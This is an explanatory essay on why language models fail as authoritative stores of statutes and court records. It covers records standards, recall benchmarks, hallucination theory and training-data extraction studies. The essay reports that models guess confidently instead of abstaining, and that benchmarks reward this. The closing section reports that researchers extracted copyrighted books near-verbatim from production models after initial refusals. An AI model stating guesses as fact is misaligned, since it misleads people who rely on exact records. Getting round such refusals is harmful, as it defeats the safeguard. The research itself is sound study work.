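# Why trained models are unreliable stores of authoritative records

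## What makes a record authoritative, and how a model holds text

An authoritative record is a text whose exact wording, version and source a responsible body has fixed. Common examples are statutes, court judgments and patients' charts. Small differences in wording matter in these texts. A claim can fail because a rule has "and" where a reader remembered "or", and a nurse has to give the exact dose in the chart. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it in small pieces, after training on a very large body of writing. That writing includes statutes and medical texts, so a model can often answer a question about a law without looking it up. Researchers call this closed-book answering. Many products add retrieval, in which software fetches passages from an outside collection and places them in the prompt before the model answers, but the closed-book case shows what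 the model itself holds.

### What a record has to offer

The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2016), gives four characteristics of an authoritative record in its records-management standard, ISO 15489-1: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be, and that the named author made it at the stated time. It is reliable if its contents are a full and accurate account of the facts, which is why ISO wants people with direct knowledge to record those facts at the time or soon after. This matters more for a patient's chart than for a statute, because the statute is itself the law rather than a report of it. A record has integrity if it is "complete and unaltered", with every authorized change visible and traceable. It is useable if people can find, retrieve and interpret it within a reasonable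 time.

ISO also treats a record as content plus metadata covering who made it, when, under what identifier, and what anyone has done to it since. Content without metadata is not authoritative, so on this view even an accurate document with no date, author or reference number is a poor record.

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) deals specifically with legal texts. It is a model statute for US states that publish their law online, and it is meant to guard against alteration. A file passes through many computers between the state and the reader, and a change at any of them can be almost impossible to notice. Under the Act, a state names an official publisher for each kind of legal material. The publisher must be a government agency, officer or employee, even if a commercial firm does the printing, and must give readers a way to check that their copy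 matches the official one. Utah did this for its administrative code with hashes, which are short strings that software computes from a file. Altering a single comma changes the hash, so readers can compute the hash of their copy and compare it with the one the state published. Under the Act, courts presume that authenticated material is accurate, and anyone who disputes it has to prove the error.

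The Act also obliges publishers to preserve law that no longer applies. A lawsuit today may depend on rights under a statute that the legislature has since amended or repealed, so a lawyer often needs the text in force on a given date rather than the latest version.

ISO and the Act together give six things to check in any purported record: authenticity, integrity, completeness, a known version and date, a citable location, and a body responsible for the text.

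### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its developers start with a large network of numbers, called weights, and run training text through it. At each position, the network uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. After this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the same weights further in post-training so that the model answers questions helpfully instead of merely continuing a text. The finished model consists of the weights and does not include the training text. A separate body of theory addresses how much of that text the weights can retain.

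To produce an answer, software feeds the prompt to the model, receives the probabilities for the next token, and draws one token roughly in proportion to them, which is called sampling. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Nothing in this loop opens a file, looks up an entry or compares the output with a source.

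Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole sequence of tokens:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The probability that a model recites a text exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token. For simplicity, suppose a statute section has 58 words and each word is one token. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 99% at every step, sampling reproduces the whole section about 56% of the time. At 99.9% a word, the figure is 94%. Software can instead take the most probable token every time, which makes the output repeatable, but the section comes out right only if the correct word ranks first at all 58 positions. Verbatim recall, reproducing a text word for word from the weights, does happen when training has pushed the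 probabilities along a passage close to certainty.

Petroni and colleagues also published some of these probabilities. They used BERT, an early model that fills in a blank in a sentence using the words on both sides. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, which was Florence, BERT assigned about 17% each to Rome and Florence, 15% to Naples, 9% to Milan and 8% to Bologna. A database either has an entry for Conti's birthplace or lacks one, and would not split that entry equally between Rome and Florence. Petroni and colleagues also noticed that BERT's wrong answers were generally of the right type, such as a city where a city belonged. The legal equivalent would be a wrong section number that looks like a real one.

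Newer and much larger models show the same behavior on obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Asking again is therefore an easy way to expose some guesses, but it fails when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes this limit on agreement checks.

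### Gist, wording and location

A person may know what a statute does but not its exact wording, or be able to recite it but not know its number. Models have the same gaps, and researchers have begun to test each kind of recall separately.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, has models write essays, which requires spotting the issue, choosing the rule and applying it. A second task gives models only a provision's citation, in the form a German lawyer would use, and asks for the text without access to any documents. It scores the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the official wording appears in the output in the same order, so even a legally accurate paraphrase gets partial credit at best. The *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) covers 3,165 provisions, with questions such as what Article 16 of China's law on mediating and arbitrating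 labor disputes contains, and its instructions explicitly forbid any paraphrase or explanation.

Recalling where a passage appears is harder still, at least for small models. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian law, measured section recall, the share of the statutory sections used in the reference answer that a model also cited. Qwen3-4B scored 57.9% with the statute in front of it and 9.8% without it. CLeAR-4B, a model fine-tuned for the task, fell from 78.1% to 16.5%. Without the statute, both also produced substantially more quotations that the researchers could not trace to it. These models have about four billion weights, far fewer than the best systems of late 2026, so their scores can't be assumed to hold for those systems. But there is a structural reason to expect location to be the weak point. Metzler, Tay and colleagues observed in *Rethinking Search* (2021) that language models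 learn assertions from their training text without learning which document each one came from. A model can learn a passage's section number only to the extent that the number appears near the passage in that text.

### Kinds of error

Hallucination is the general term for false content stated as fact. The psychological term "confabulation" covers the same thing and is arguably better, since no perception is involved. A model has hallucinated if it tells a tenant that the statutory notice period is 30 days when it is 60, whether or not it cites a source.

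A fabricated citation is a hallucination that names a case, statute section or paper that does not exist. In the best-known instance, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who had filed non-existent cases and quotations generated by ChatGPT.

A misstatement gives a false account of a real source, misquotes it or puts it in the wrong place. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give an example in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. A user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer that says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) cites a real rule on the right topic, but the next subparagraph, 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Checking that the citation exists would not catch this error. It would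 also miss the seven other failures that Taranukhin and Shwartz list besides non-existence, including law from the wrong jurisdiction, a rule that has since changed, and a dissent presented as controlling law.

Small errors in wording can change the legal meaning of a statute. *CLaw* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese statutes, found such errors in the recitations of DeepSeek-R1, the best performer in its recitation test, along with text mixed in from other articles.

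Abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know, as in "I cannot give the exact text of that section; please check the official code." For an authoritative record, this is often the right reply, and it is certainly better than an answer that is almost correct. However, *CLaw* counts refusals to recite public statutes as failures, and Taranukhin and Shwartz object to blanket refusals because they withhold information that the user could safely have had. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Since developers tune their models to do well on tests, they have had little incentive to train them to abstain.

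### The proposal to use models in place of collections

The modern idea that a model might replace a store of facts dates from a 2019 paper by Petroni and colleagues at Facebook AI Research. They turned facts into sentences with a blank and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%, with generous help from the researchers. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, BERT scored 74.5%. The researchers suggested that models trained on ever more text might become a viable alternative to databases extracted from text.

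That result is less impressive than it looks. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22% on the same questions. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) summarizes the replies that followed. One group attributed the performance to names that are easy to guess from; all five of BERT's top guesses for Conti, for example, were Italian cities. Others found that the answers changed when the question was paraphrased, negated or asked in another language. Every answer in the 2019 test was also a single token, so the test didn't measure whether the model could reproduce a record's wording.

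A search engine keeps an index of the documents each term appears in, uses it to retrieve candidates, and then ranks them. In 2021, Metzler and colleagues at Google Research proposed removing the index and training one model to do the whole job.

A search engine returns a list of documents that the user still has to read. An official database of statutes is harder to use, because it works best for people who already know the section number or the legal term. Someone with an eviction notice knows neither, and wants to know what to do by Friday. That person can ask a model in ordinary words, and the model combines material from many documents and can reply in the person's own language. Nobody has to design a schema that sets in advance which kinds of fact the system will hold. These large benefits explain why people ask models about the law regardless of the error rates.

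Metzler and colleagues proposed the most ambitious plan for replacing the index, but they did not think ordinary language models could do it. They called these models dilettantes, prone to hallucination and unable to justify a statement by pointing to a document. They proposed a new kind of model that would learn document identifiers along with words and support its answers with references to primary sources. They left open how to add new documents without damaging what the model had already learned, and how to make it forget a removed document, which privacy law can require. By their own account, then, models lacked most of what a records office would need.

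### One section, from a database and from a model

Minnesota enacted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act in 2013 and codified the act's duty to authenticate as section 3E.05 of Minnesota Statutes. Suppose a user requests the text of that section from both the official database and a closed-book model.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes publishes the section with a heading, two sentences (58 words) and a history line that traces them to chapter 7 of the Laws of 2013. The 2013 edition also has a note saying that the section does not take effect until January 1, 2015. The 2017 edition has the same two sentences but no note. A reader in 2014 who had the right words without the note would have mistaken a future duty for a present one.

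The model receives the words of the request and generates a continuation. A strong model may well output both sentences correctly, but many other texts are nearly identical. *UELMA Enactments*, a table from the American Association of Law Libraries (AALL), lists 24 jurisdictions with some version of the Act. Arkansas has since joined them, with its counterpart at § 25-46-105, according to Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025). The Commission's draft differs from Minnesota's two sentences only in referring to "Section 4" instead of "section 3E.04". This repetition should help a model reproduce the gist and most of the wording, but it helps much less with the cross-reference, the one detail that identifies the text as Minnesota's.

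| Property | Official database | Closed-book model |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Comes from the official publisher, which owes readers a way to check their copy | Nothing ties the output to the Revisor's file |
| Integrity | Readers can compare a copy with the official text | Any token can differ, and a wrong cross-reference looks as good as the right one |
| Completeness | Heading, both sentences, history line, and the note where one applies | The output may omit the note, with no sign of a gap |
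| Version and date | Separate editions for 2013 and 2017 | No edition; training may have mixed text from several years and states |
| Citable location | § 3E.05, with the session law behind it | The section number came from the user's request |
| Responsible body | The Revisor of Statutes | No public body answers for the wording |

The model can add a history line and an edition year if the user asks, but it generates them by the same process as the two sentences above them, so they are not evidence that those sentences are correct. Even when the output is correct to the last comma, the user can confirm that only by opening the Revisor's page.

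## What theory says about storing facts in a model's weights

A model's weights are a fixed set of numbers, so they can hold only a finite amount of information. A model too small to hold all of a country's case law cannot recite all of it, however long it is trained. Size is the easiest theoretical limit to measure, but it is probably not the most important one for the largest models.

### How much the weights can hold

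Researchers measure a model's capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on nothing but biographies of up to 20 million invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. Because these facts are random, a model can only memorize them, and they amount to about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The researchers calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and values.

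Models of very different shapes leveled off at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching that level took 1,000 exposures to each fact. With only 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They stress that this is knowledge a model can use to answer questions, which is different from reciting a text word for word.

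Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704 bits, and no string helps to predict another. As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This test is closer to what storing a record requires, because a model can reproduce a random string only by memorizing every token. These models had at most 20 million parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's had at most about half a billion, so applying either figure to the largest models is an extrapolation.

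American case law is a good test because much of it is available in one place. The Caselaw Access Project, run by Harvard's law library with partners, scanned 40 million pages of US court decisions. Those pages contain 6.7 million cases spanning 360 years, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Developers train models on these decisions, which are included in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open collection of training text. *LawngNLI* (2022), a legal benchmark built from the same source, puts the corpus at about 12 billion words, three times the length of English Wikipedia. Assuming 1.3 tokens and six characters per word, that is about 16 billion tokens, or 72 billion bytes.

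English is fairly predictable, so a model has to store only the part of those bytes that it could not have predicted. Wikipedia is a rough stand-in for court opinions. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a model compressed Wikipedia text in six languages to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte. That model had trained only on synthetic data, so one trained on English would probably do better. At 0.9 to 2.4 bits per byte, the case law would compress to between 65 and 173 billion bits.

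According to Elon Musk, xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, a figure the testing firm Artificial Analysis repeated in its launch article for *AA-Omniscience* (2025). At 2 to 3.6 bits each, those parameters could hold 6 to 11 trillion bits, so the entire corpus of US case law would fill at most 3% of that capacity. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold only 16 to 29 billion bits, and the corpus is 2 to 11 times larger than that. Capacity alone therefore rules out complete recall of the corpus for small models but not for the largest.

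But the corpus has to share the weights with everything else in training. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a model the size of Grok 4 trained on the same amount and divided its capacity in proportion to the text, case law would be about 0.1% of the tokens and would get 6 to 12 billion bits. That is between 4% and 18% of the bits needed to store it. In practice, training gives more capacity to text that recurs than to text that appears once, so most court opinions would get even less than a proportional share.

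Allen-Zhu and Li tested this kind of competition. They filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom the model would rarely see. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, its capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in a run with 100 exposures and none of the added biographies. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, like a site's name at the start of each of its pages, cut the 20-fold loss to a factor of two. A developer who cared about case law could presumably recover much of the lost capacity by repeating and labeling the case-law text.

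*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic calculation by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Morris and colleagues found that once the amount of ordinary web text exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual passages and more about general patterns. This suits most purposes, but records such as statutes need to be reproduced exactly. Even a model that memorized the scanned case law perfectly would also have memorized its character-recognition errors, though a corrected version exists.

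### Facts that appear only once

Most court decisions are obscure, and a given filing date or docket number may appear in a model's training text once or never. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that such facts cause errors even when the training text contains no mistakes and the model has more than enough capacity.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. A birthday is arbitrary, whereas 572 < 120,523 follows from the rules of arithmetic. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

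Suppose the training text contains ten sentences that each give someone's birthday. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are each about a different person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate, the share of training examples whose subject appears exactly once, is 3 in 10. An estimate dating back to Alan Turing uses this share as the chance that the next such sentence will be about someone new. A calibrated model generates sentences with the same frequencies, so about 30% of the birthdays it produces should belong to people it has never encountered. It has no information about those people's birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person.

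Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to question c, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For 100 million birthday statements with a singleton rate of 20%, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum drops to about 8%. With ten thousand, the third term alone is 90 points, so the formula gives no useful minimum. The ten-sentence example illustrates the idea but is far too small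 for the theorem to guarantee any errors.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. A docket number nearly fits these assumptions, but the wording of a statute does not because much of it is predictable. A model that had seen only other states' versions of Minnesota's section on authentication might produce most of it correctly.

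Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object to a related assumption in the 2023 proof, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which implies that a model could almost never guess a new fact correctly. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and found that training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct discoveries. But the discoveries came from the same region as the hallucinations. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, their theory predicts one falsehood for every discovery. A chemist can test the candidates in a laboratory, but a lawyer with two possible wordings of a section can only look it up, which defeats the purpose of asking the model.

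The bound also depends on how often a record appears. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear several times. They give published articles as an example, since authors advertise them. The same should hold for a Supreme Court decision that hundreds of later opinions cite, while an unpublished trial-court order that nobody cited is at much greater risk of being hallucinated. The singleton argument therefore does not explain hallucinations about well-documented cases, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes whether a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from how often it does. The theorem is compatible with a very low error rate when the missing facts make up only a small share of the total.

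### Long passages

A birthday is a few tokens long, but a court opinion runs to thousands, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, it has a 94% chance of sampling a 58-token section without a mistake, but only about a 61% chance for 500 tokens (0.999 to the power of 500). The average judgment in *HKJudge* (2026), a collection of 4,000 criminal judgments from Hong Kong, has 1,632 tokens. The median US Supreme Court opinion in *CuRIAM* (2023), which covers statutory interpretation cases from the 2019 term, has about 4,500, and the longest has almost 15,000.

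| Length in tokens | 99.9% per token | 99.99% per token | 99.999% per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1,632 (average Hong Kong criminal judgment) | 20% | 85% | 98% |
| 4,500 (median Supreme Court opinion) | 1% | 64% | 96% |
| 15,000 (longest opinion) | less than 0.0001% | 22% | 86% |

To have a 99% chance of reproducing the median Supreme Court opinion exactly, a model would need an error rate of at most about one token in 450,000.

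The multiplication is exact as long as each probability is the chance of the correct token given that all the earlier ones were correct. Using the same figure for every token in every document is doubtful, because errors are neither independent nor equally likely everywhere. Once a model has produced "beyond a reasonable", the next word is close to certain, but the page number in a citation may be little better than a guess.

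Errors also cluster by document. If a model recites 100 statutes of 500 tokens each, getting 98 exactly right and 5% of the tokens wrong in the other two, its average error rate is 0.1% per token. The same rate gave 61% above, yet here 98% of the statutes are correct. A user can therefore infer very little from the average error rate per token about how many documents are entirely correct, and the table is best read as an illustration, not a forecast. Experiments that extract memorized text show how long exact passages get in practice.

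Dependence between tokens also affects what follows the first mistake. A model that writes "must" for "shall" may return to the official text at the next word, while one that starts on the wrong subsection may recite it to the end. Both recitations fail an exact-match test, but the second does far more harm.

Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time does not explain hallucination statistically, because any probability distribution over whole documents can also be expressed as next-token probabilities. They allow that a model with limited computing power may start a sentence that has no true ending. Longer passages are harder to recall exactly, but enough repetition in training can push the error rate on a particular passage close to zero.

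### Whether abstaining escapes the bound

A model can avoid giving a false answer by replying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator, and declined everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a program would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained.

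Base models tend to be calibrated because the training objective rewards it. If a model gave too much probability to some large class of answers, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so training tends to remove the excess. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala take this as a sign that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Worse calibration does not always come with less hallucination, however. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that training with differential privacy, a method that limits what a model can retain about any single example, worsened calibration and increased hallucination.

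*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) raises a harder problem for abstention. Guo and Li consider a closed world in which the model has seen every true fact and only has to accept those and reject everything else. This is easy with unlimited memory, but a model with limited memory has to make some errors. They prove that, under a standard training objective and when true statements are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, the best use of limited memory is to give high confidence to every true fact and the same high confidence to some false ones. This is better than forgetting a few facts or becoming slightly unsure of all of them. Their experiments on random strings and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, showed this tendency. A model in this position can't abstain on only those false statements, because it is just as confident in them as in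 the true facts.

Their theorem also puts a price on avoiding such errors. To accept all n true items while wrongly accepting a fraction ε of the false ones, a model needs about

$$n \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits}$$

Recognizing the 6.7 million decisions in the Caselaw Access Project, with a false-acceptance rate of one in a million, would take about 20 bits per case, or 134 million bits in total. This is roughly 0.002% of the lower capacity estimate for a model the size of Grok 4. In principle, recognizing which cases exist takes very little memory compared with storing what they say. Guo and Li caution that the memory a model actually devotes to one family of facts can be far smaller than its total capacity. Still, these figures suggest that when a very large model invents a case, its training is a more likely cause than a lack of space.

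Part of the trouble with training is that grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench could give any credit for "I don't know". They propose including a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better.

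*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in the paper that introduced *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law and health. Models answer closed-book, and their instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. One sample question asks which county contained the farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, decided by the Arkansas Supreme Court in 1963. (It was Faulkner County.) Another model sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a), which give three measures:

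$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It doesn't measure how many such questions there were.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus also led on law, and Grok 4 led on health. Among models with public weights, larger ones were generally more accurate, as expected from the capacity argument, but they did not consistently hallucinate less.

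Scores have risen a lot since then. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Comparing these scores with those from 2025 understates the progress, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy. The gap between 79 and 67 means that Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong. On the remaining 9% or so, it was partially correct or abstained. When it did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

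The index encourages this to some extent. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That target is much too low for a statute or a drug dose. With the nine-point penalty, the same answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while a model that declined every question would score zero. Fable 5.2 might abstain more often, though, if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

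Models can abstain much more strictly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so post-training can largely avoid the problem that Kalai and Vempala described, at least for short factual questions. However, a low rate is not evidence of broad knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and is too small to store all of US case law in its weights.

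## Experiments that extract training text word for word

Capacity estimates give an upper limit on how much a model's weights could hold. To find out what a particular model's weights contain, researchers try to get training text back out of it, a process called extraction. They give the model the opening of a passage from the training text (the prefix) and compare its continuation with the real one. If a long continuation matches, and a good model could not have predicted it without having seen the text, the weights must hold that text in some form, because the model had no other source.

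### Measuring a single passage

The passage is usually 100 tokens long, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation (about 38 words). In the older form of the test, the software takes the most probable token at every step, and the passage counts as extracted only if all 50 are correct. The newer form measures how probable the exact continuation is. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens and calls the result p_z. The software runs the whole passage through the model once and reads off the probability of each correct token, so no sampling is needed.

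Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p_z, the probability that the model generates it word for word when prompted with the preceding text, is at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding because the model must give the correct tokens an average (geometric mean) probability of about 87% to reach it. In a novel published after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models, no passage had a p_z as high as one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

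The same number shows how many attempts an exact copy would take. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the formula for the number of attempts n needed to have a probability p of at least one exact copy:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If p_z is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of reproducing the passage at least once. A quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a p_z of 35% in Llama 1 30B, an early Meta model, so it would take seven attempts to reach the same chance. Someone who wants the text of a statute usually asks once. A threshold of 0.1% is therefore reasonable for proving that the weights hold a passage, but far too low for relying on the output.

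### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) identified three factors that make extraction easier. They mainly studied the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. Their main sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so its percentages show trends, not how much of the Pile a model has memorized overall.

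A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models' better general prediction does not fully explain this increase, because a GPT-2 model trained on different text completed only 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Longer prompts also increased the share that the largest model reproduced, from 33% with 50 tokens of prefix to 65% with 450 tokens.

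Repetition in the training text was the third factor. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, and reproduced passages steadily more often as the number of copies rose. This fits the theoretical result that facts seen only once are the ones at risk, but the number of copies doesn't fully predict which passages can be extracted. In another model family, T5, passages with about 140 copies were easier to extract than passages with 159 to 196, because many of those with about 140 were mostly blank space. The largest GPT-Neo model also failed to reproduce some passages that occurred thousands of times, though it often got only a few unimportant characters wrong.

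Carlini and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from training text to protect privacy. In one comparison, this cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies. The same measure is a drawback for anyone who wants a model to recite statutes, because it removes the repetition that produces exact recall.

The failures in this study resemble the errors that matter in legal research. One prompt was a page of quotations that broke off at "A new idea is first". The largest model correctly finished the quotation and credited it to William James, as the original page did. The 2.7-billion-parameter model got the next eight words right, then made up a different ending and credited it to George Bernard Shaw.

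### Books in models with public weights

An average over a whole training set can hide large differences between texts. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with public weights, moving a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B, which had trained on a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books called Books3, had memorized the most. On average, only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 were extractable from it, yet it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel in the same collection, the extractable share was below 0.4% in every model.

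Results for one model are also a poor guide to results for another of similar size. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B.

Even in the best-memorized books, some passages were easier to extract than others. Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing continuations that covered about 91% of the Harry Potter book, but at least a 50% chance for continuations that covered only 43%. Longer prefixes help with some books. Lengthening the prefix from 50 tokens to 800 raised the extractable share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%, but some long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* could not be extracted at any prefix length the researchers tried.

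These tests supply the true text before every continuation, so they don't show that a model can reproduce a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately with Harry Potter. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, in which the software keeps several candidate continuations and favors the most probable overall. The model generated nearly the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. After the opening words, it relied almost entirely on its own output, so an early mistake could have spoiled the rest, but none did. This is the best evidence in these studies that weights can hold a very long text almost exactly.

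The copy would still be unreliable as a record. Most differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, but the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph, which in a statute could be an exception. The model also tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers' program inserted the heading of the next one. On a 10,000-word statute, a score of 0.992 could mean about 80 wrong or missing words.

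### Books in commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They used fourteen books, including a control published too recently for any of the models to have trained on it. They supplied a short passage from the start of each book and counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words.

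Researchers recovered at least 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two are in copyright in the United States (*1984* and the first Harry Potter book) and two are not (*The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*). For Harry Potter, the best run recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most runs on the books in copyright recovered 10% or less. The control yielded nothing, as expected.

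The researchers tuned the settings for each model separately, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. They are also poor estimates of how much text the models hold in general. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, which made the sample unusually favorable for extraction. But GPT-4.1 produced more text when they started again at each chapter, so a low figure may reflect the method more than the weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused to continue the books, and an ordinary user would have got much less from them. All four models are now well behind the best systems of late 2026, which could yield more or less text.

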